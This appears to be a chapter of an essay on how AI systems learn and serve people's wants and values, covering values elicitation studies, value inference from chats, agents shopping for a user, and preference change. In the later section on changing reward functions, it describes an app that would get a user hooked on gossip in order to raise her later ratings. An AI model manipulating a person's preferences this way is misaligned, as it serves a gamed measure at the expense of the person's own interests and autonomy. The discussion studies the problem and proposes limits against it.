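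The trial had only seven or eight people in each group, and Barua and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the automatic adjustment. It is unclear whether the 11.5 changes reflect what people discovered about their preferences or what they agreed to because a message proposed it. The comparison group shows the opposite problem, since a list of preferences soon goes out of date if nobody revisits it.

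### Asking as well as watching

A machine could learn about people by both watching and asking them. A 2018 proposal would use a person's face, posture or questionnaire answers to estimate what she likes, her choices to estimate what she wants, and her statements to estimate what she approves of. Any combination of the three is possible. Many people enjoy a hobby and approve of it but can rarely bring themselves to start, so a machine that counted only choices would infer that the hobby had no value to them. Some addicts want a drug that they neither enjoy nor approve of.

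Each channel would produce its own reward function, and the machine would then combine them. For example, Bob is on a diet and has a sweet tooth. The numbers in this example are invented.

| What happens | Liking | Wanting | Approving | Total | Total if approving counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob sees the biscuits and eats them | 10 | 10 | −14 | 6 | −8 |
| Bob sees the biscuits and resists | 0 | −10 | 5 | −5 | 0 |
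| Bob never sees the biscuits | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

A helpful machine puts the biscuits on the table if the three channels have equal weights, and in the cupboard if approving counts double. The channels themselves don't determine which weights are right, and the proposal leaves that choice to be made case by case. As long as no weight is negative, keeping the biscuits out of sight is at least as good as making Bob resist them.

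The channels also overlap. When Mira goes to the dentist, she chooses something she approves of but doesn't enjoy, so her choices already partly reflect what she approves of. And if wanting gets any positive weight, an addict's craving counts in favour of giving him the drug. Someone might reasonably think the craving should count for nothing, or only as a discomfort to relieve.

People can approve of an act without saying what they value. Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman tried to elicit the values themselves in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). They define a value by what a person pays attention to when making a choice that matters to her. A chatbot interviewed each participant about how ChatGPT should answer a divisive question, such as a request for advice about an abortion. When people replied with a slogan, the chatbot asked what they would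 look out for in such a situation, then wrote up the answer as a short "values card" for them to check. If Mira did this for her Sunday calls, her card might mention pauses in which her sister seems to be deciding whether to admit something, which is much more useful to an assistant than "family".

Participants then read stories about someone who had moved from acting on one card to acting on another, and judged whether the person had become wiser. The researchers combined these judgments into a "moral graph", in which arrows lead to the values people considered wiser. About 89 percent of the 500 Americans who took part felt well represented by the process, and about as many thought the graph was fair even if their own value hadn't come out on top. These figures are high for such divisive subjects, but they measure satisfaction with the process and can't be used to judge whether Mira listens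 for those pauses when she is tired. Edelman and colleagues have since argued, in *Full-Stack Alignment*, for using richer descriptions of values like these in institutions as well as in AI systems.

Interviews can also help with simpler preferences. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 400 people to describe the feed they would like on the social network Bluesky. Some of them then had an interview with a language model about the feed's purpose, the topics it should include and the kinds of post that would spoil it. Someone who wants light-hearted humour, for example, may never have considered how much sarcasm she can take. When people compared the resulting feeds, 48 percent preferred the one based on the interview, 29 percent preferred the one based on their own first description, and the rest were neutral. Others received similar guidance in writing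 instead of an interview, and their preferences split almost evenly. People in this study could say at once what they wanted, but they left out much of what would decide whether the feed pleased them.

### Recognising oneself in a model's description

Language models can also infer values from conversations in which nobody asks about them. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people chat with a chatbot for several weeks about everyday topics such as work, friends and dinner. A model then used the chats to predict each person's answers to Schwartz's 57-item values questionnaire. Its predictions matched people's own answers moderately well, though it tended to overestimate how much they cared about self-direction and underestimate how much they cared about tradition.

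By the end of a two-hour interview about the results, 13 of the 20 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values. All 20 had also chosen between two unlabelled charts of their values, one based on their own answers and one on the model's, and 15 preferred the chart based on their own. At least eight people were therefore convinced that AI can understand human values even though they thought the model's chart represented their values less well.

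The chart they preferred isn't necessarily more accurate. Someone who wrongly thinks she is adventurous will say so on a questionnaire, then recognise herself in a chart that repeats it. People may also agree with an inaccurate chart from the model. In 1949 the psychologist Bertram Forer reported that students who were all given the same personality sketch, but believed it was written about them individually, rated its accuracy above 4 out of 5 on average. In choice blindness experiments, people defend answers they never gave when those answers are presented as their own.

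Researchers can rule out suggestion by asking people for their opinions before showing them a model's ratings. *Value Faces* (Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) did this with 18 people, who supplied 79 chat histories with friends, relatives, colleagues and groups. A language model rated each conversation for Schwartz's ten values, and the researchers averaged the ratings for each relationship. Before seeing any results, participants said how far they agreed with statements such as that they showed more benevolence towards one person than another. Excluding neutral answers, the direction of their answers matched the model's ratings 71 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

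Nobody could have picked up these answers from the model, so suggestion can't explain the match. But the researchers asked only about the largest differences the model had found for each person, up to ten, and agreement on smaller ones would probably have been lower. General knowledge may also account for some of the agreement, since most people would guess, without reading her messages, that a student shows more concern for achievement with her adviser than with her friends. And the study concerns values people display in particular relationships, which may not be the ones they hold most deeply.

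Once participants had seen their profiles, the evidence became harder to interpret. One man had a low score for self-direction with a particular friend, and took it to mean that he was being supportive. He may have discovered something real, or he might equally have found a flattering explanation for a score that reflected what the two of them happened to talk about. Giving some participants another person's profile would help, because if they recognised themselves in that too, recognition would be weak evidence that a profile was accurate. A better test would be to use each profile to predict something that the person's own account doesn't, such as whether Mira will turn down a nicer flat that is far from the station.

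### What assistants do with wants and values

An assistant with a correct description of someone's values still has to turn it into actions, which is easier with concrete preferences. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* tested this on copies of six familiar kinds of website, where AI agents bought milk, booked flights and looked for restaurants on behalf of a user called Sarah. The instructions gave Sarah an abstract value such as tradition, a concrete preference such as vegan food, or neither. Four agents completed 427 usable runs.

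Agents given a preference mostly went straight to the matching control, such as a price filter, while those given a value more often began by working out what it might mean on that page. One agent decided to look for a family-owned or long-established café because Sarah valued tradition, then searched the descriptions for signs of ownership. Others formed the same intention but filtered for more than four stars and took the first result. When nothing on the page suited the value, some agents interpreted it loosely, for example by describing organic milk as innovative.

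Discount and best-seller badges, which are designed to prompt impulse buying, interfered with both kinds of instruction. An agent based on GPT-4o took 5.9 steps on average to serve a value on pages without badges, and 2.6 on pages with them. Some of that gap may come from differences between the tasks, since only six of the 14 had badges, but the effect remained after the researchers controlled for task type. When Sarah was said to be frugal, agents buying headphones chose the first pair with a discount badge even when comparable pairs without one cost less. With no instructions about Sarah, they tended to choose cheap, highly rated products. These agents used models from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may be less affected by badges.

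Developers also decide in advance how much weight an assistant should give to different things a person wants. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models, which sets out how the company wants them to behave and why. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to attend to a user's immediate desires, her final goals, the unstated standards an answer should meet, her right to make her own decisions, and her wellbeing.

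Suppose Mira asks Claude to shorten a message to her sister's doctor. Her immediate desire is a shorter message. Her final goal is an appointment with a specialist, so Claude might point out that she has left out the most worrying symptom. An unstated standard is that the message should still sound like her. If Claude thinks a phone call would work better, it can say so, but she decides whether to send the message. If she mentions that she hasn't slept properly for a week, Claude might also say something about that out of concern for her wellbeing.

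These categories overlap with the distinction between wants and values but don't match it exactly. A final goal can be as short-lived as an appointment, and wellbeing is about what is good for Mira, whereas what she values here is her sister's recovery. The constitution comes closer to values when it discusses dependence. It accepts the kinds of reliance on Claude that a person would endorse on reflection, and says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone we go back to because they do us good. This describes what Anthropic is aiming for. *Values in the Wild* (2025) examined what Claude does in practice by sorting its responses to the values users express. The categories range from enthusiastic support to open resistance. Between them is reframing a user's concern from another point of view, which may also change what the user cares about.

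### When the system changes the person

Most methods for teaching machines what people want assume that those wants don't change during learning. Micah Carroll and colleagues dropped this assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). In their model, a person's reward function is part of the situation the machine acts on, so each action can change both the world and how the person later judges it.

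An invented example shows why this causes trouble. Mira reads novels in the evenings. She rates a week of novels at 5 and a week of celebrity gossip at 1. An app could leave her alone, or it could fill her first week with gossip. After that week of gossip, she would be hooked and would rate gossip at 8 and novels at 2. The table compares the app's two options over three weeks.

| Whose ratings count | Leave her alone | Get her hooked |
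|---|---|---|
| Mira's at the start | 15 | 3 |
| Mira's once she is hooked | 6 | 24 |
| The ones she has in each week | 15 | 17 |

Leaving Mira alone scores higher on her original ratings, and getting her hooked scores higher on her later ones. Getting her hooked also wins in the last row, by 17 to 15, even though that row seems a fair compromise because it counts only how pleased she is with each week as it comes. An app that planned only one week ahead would compare 5 with 1 and leave her alone, so in this example the damage comes from looking further ahead. An app that maximised her satisfaction over three weeks would find the plan to get her hooked by itself, even if nobody intended it.

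*Constructive Alignment*, summarising this work, explains that familiar training methods each implicitly favour some moment in a person's life. Inverse reinforcement learning favours the preferences she had when she demonstrated what she wanted, reinforcement learning from human feedback favours her judgment after the interaction, and recommender systems favour whatever engages her now.

Carroll and colleagues consider a cautious rule, which allows a machine to do only what is at least as good as doing nothing according to every reward function the person might have. The rule prevents the machine from getting Mira hooked, since her original ratings count against it, but it also rules out a good deal of help. If Mira were already hooked and an app could lead her back to novels, her present ratings would count against that. Doing nothing is always allowed, and in practice it may often be the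 only option that is. Callard's student, who was bored by the music she hoped to love, might get no help from a machine that followed this rule.

*Constructive Alignment* starts from the premise that AI systems will influence what people want, and tries to define which influence is acceptable. It divides preferences into four layers. Mira's wish to stay on the sofa this Sunday is a short-term want, and getting her sister to a specialist is an instrumental goal. Being someone who looks after her family belongs to the identity layer, along with her other lasting commitments. The fourth layer is abstract values such as benevolence. Much of what people ordinarily call their values, such as Mira's care for her sister, would therefore fall in the identity layer.

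The proposal then sets five limits on a system that is trying to improve someone's life:

- It shouldn't set the layers against one another, for example by feeding wants that undermine a commitment.
- The person should approve, at the end, of how things went.
- Her preferences shouldn't move too far or too fast from where they would have gone otherwise.
- She shouldn't end up with more false beliefs about the facts her preferences depend on.
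- When the system is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The second limit does little by itself, because a hooked Mira would look back on her three weeks and approve, based on preferences the app gave her. The third limit is meant to catch this by comparing her with how she would have turned out if events had gone differently. Someone has to choose which alternative to use. For a teaching program, *Constructive Alignment* suggests how the student would have turned out with a human tutor, because good teaching is supposed to change people. Someone also has to decide how much change is too much, and a cap on the amount doesn't distinguish a student who learns to love quartets from one who gets hooked on gossip.

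It is uncertain how much feeds change people. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a trial with 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X that lasted up to six months around the 2024 American election. They randomly gave each person either the platforms' usual ranking or one of five others meant to bring people together or inform them. The new rankings narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. They also led people to spend slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit and slightly more on X, and to report somewhat worse experiences. Wellbeing didn't detectably change. The trial changed rankings only on desktop computers, so a platform that changed its ranking everywhere might have a larger effect. Feelings about a party can also shift without any change in what a person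 values.

These rankings followed the researchers' aims rather than the users', which invites the charge of paternalism, especially since people enjoyed the result slightly less. Engagement ranking isn't neutral either, because a feed has to put something first, and a company that ranks by engagement chooses what people will see for the sake of its revenue. But that doesn't show that researchers, or an assistant with a theory about Mira's values, would choose better for her than she would.

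The charge is strongest when a system acts on a value the person hasn't recognised or agreed to. If an assistant infers from Mira's viewings that she wants to live near the station because of her sister, it can tell her so and let her disagree. But if it drops every other flat from the list without telling her, she can't correct a mistake and may come to believe that those are the only flats available. An engagement ranking is hardest to defend in the opposite case, where a person has clearly said what she wants and the feed keeps offering what she clicks on at eleven at night.

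People often ask for help resisting their own wants, much as Beth helped herself by taking the long way round to avoid the doughnuts. If Mira tells an app to hide gossip on weeknights, hiding it isn't paternalism, even though she would click on it if she saw it. It is harder to decide what the app should do if she tries to cancel the instruction at eleven o'clock at night. It could delay the change until the next morning, when a passing craving would probably be gone. If she still wants the gossip then, the app should show it to her.
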